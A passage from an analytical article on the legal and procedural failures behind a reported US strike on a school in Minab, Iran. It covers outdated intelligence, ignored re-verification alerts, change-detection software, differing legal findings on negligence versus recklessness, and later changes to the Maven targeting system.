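Such a search is useful mainly when it finds something, because many village schools have no website and an empty result proves little about a building. A result that places a school inside a supposed naval base is a reason to stop at once. The search also uses evidence independent of the Defense Intelligence Agency's file. As Orenstein points out, military lawyers who started their review from the agency's label could not have exposed the mistake.

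Someone could have done this work once for all attack planners by putting the school on a "no strike" list. An article in Lawfare treats keeping these lists up to date as one of the measures the law requires, and a school with a public address is among the easiest entries to add. It is hard to think of a military reason to leave it off, because the list can be updated in peacetime, without alerting the enemy or delaying any attack.

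### Information the United States already had

Chennamkulath, drawing on Bloomberg's account, reports that at least some American analysts had identified the walls, the entrances and the playground, but that this information never entered the main database planners used for targeting. One of CNN's sources similarly said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes but that its findings had not reached the database. Both accounts may describe the same episode.

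If the reports are right, the planners needed only the result of work that colleagues had already done, not a new photograph. They did not have that result, but they probably should have under the British and Canadian wording, which counts information that was "reasonably available". An officer could have asked other agencies what they held on those coordinates, or the database could have run that query automatically. Intelligence services hold enormous numbers of notes, and after a disaster the one that matters looks more prominent than it was. Searching by location removes most of that difficulty, because only a few notes will concern a given building.

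The institution is mostly responsible for this failure. The planners at Central Command may never have known that the other tool existed. The customary rule places the duty to verify on each party to the conflict, so the United States can't escape that duty by dividing its knowledge between offices.

The reported warnings are more damaging. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". Planners don't have to search for a warning that is already on the screen. They only had to look at the building again, and expediency is not the kind of specific military reason that could excuse failing to do so.

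But what planners should have done about the alerts depends largely on how many there were. If 20 of the 1,250 targets had one, planners could have re-examined all 20 in a day or two, and ignoring them would be very hard to defend. If 1,000 had one, planners could have learned almost nothing about the school in particular from its alert. The alerts would still have shown that most of the list rested on old information, which is a reason to shorten the list or start later. CNN's sources have not said publicly how many targets had alerts, or whether the commander who approved the strike ever saw a warning.

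### Automated comparison of old and new images

According to Albergotti's sources, the military already had software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. Human reviewers commonly sent it a target when they noticed an anomaly, but the sources did not know whether anyone had requested this for Minab.

Running the software only after a person has seen a change defeats much of its purpose, which is to find changes that people overlook. Running it on every fixed target before the review would probably have been practicable, if the force had the computing capacity. The extra work would have come from false alarms, because almost any site acquires a new roof or a car park over ten years. If the software flagged 30 per cent of 1,250 targets and each took half an hour to resolve, the work would take 188 hours, or one shift for 24 analysts. The force would have had to set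 this up beforehand, and there is no public information on how well the software performs on Iranian towns.

### The hour of the attack and the second missile

The timing of an attack can protect people from mistakes that nobody has detected. At three in the morning the school would have been empty. A planner who is sure that a building is a barracks has no reason to consider timing for this purpose, but one who knows that some records are old could schedule strikes on the doubtful buildings for the night. If the planners were hoping to catch a commander, they had a reason to attack when they did.

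The duty to suspend a mistaken attack also applies between one missile and the next. Orenstein asks whether anyone assessed the first impact before the next missiles arrived, or whether the missiles followed a program without human reassessment. If the missiles were minutes apart and already in the air, there may have been nothing useful to do. Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet judge whether it was feasible to reassess the attack between missiles.

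### The legal findings

Human Rights Watch concluded in March that the reported facts amounted to a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". It reasoned that reliance on outdated data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and it found no evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* also points to a failure to take feasible precautions, and calls for investigators to examine how AI may have contributed at each step. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* describes a direct attack based on outdated intelligence, with an "apparent failure to verify".

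Orenstein separates two possible breaches. Attacking a civilian object violates the rule of distinction, though the United States makes an allowance for a commander who reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. Failing to check the building's current use is a separate violation. He doubts there was a war crime, because the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and no individual in the targeting chain appeared to know the building was a school. He considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. That charge doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hit a school, but it applies only to uniformed service members, so it wouldn't cover any civilian analysts who left the record unchanged.

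The UN mission went further and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. An attack that precisely hits the intended building can still be indiscriminate in law if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), which quotes the mission's report, the mission held that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly. Reuters quotes the mission as finding that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", but the mission did not find that anyone knew children were inside.

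Part of the disagreement between Orenstein and the mission is about law. He looks mainly at the crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects under the Rome Statute, while the mission considers recklessness sufficient for the crime it names. The judges in the Galić case similarly read "wilfully" as covering recklessness but not mere negligence. The rest of the disagreement is about facts. Orenstein's conclusion assumes that nobody had specifically warned the commanders, but CNN's sources describe warnings. If those warnings concerned this building, or if planners knew that much of their list was years old and attacked anyway, recklessness is a plausible finding. If the warnings never reached the people who decided, the evidence looks more like negligence.

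A breach of the duty to verify is easier to establish than recklessness because the breach follows from the age of the record, the visible changes and the time available. It doesn't depend on the anonymous accounts of warnings or on what Maven did.

The US government rejects the UN report. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story, quotes a White House spokesperson who said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council. President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, then said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. His June statement is compatible with the mission's finding of recklessness, which does not require an intent to hit a school.

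The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The investigators also lacked the American account, and Shalev reports that they wrote to Washington three times and received no answer. If American planners checked the building and had good reason to trust the file, the Pentagon could show this by releasing its inquiry with names and methods removed.

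### What the military changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's September reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information and tightened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

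Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the school from the current target list, the old label stays in the database until someone who maintains it changes the label, and another planner or program may use it later. Pentagon officials also stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, so a person must act on a flag for it to protect anyone. CNN's sources say that alerts already existed in February. More alerts will help only if officers have time to deal with them and must give a reason for dismissing them.

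These changes do not prove that the same checks were practicable on 28 February. Engineers worked on them after the strike had exposed the weakness, and the modified software, which took months to produce, was not available on the first morning of the war. American courts follow a rule that fits this case. They do not admit a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, but they may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible, if the other side disputes that.

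On that approach, the new functions in Maven show that software can do this kind of checking, but not whether the military should have had it ready by February. The stricter refreshing of planned targets is stronger evidence that a check was feasible at the time, because it mostly requires people to look again at a building before they attack it, and they already had the images, maps and comparison software to do that.
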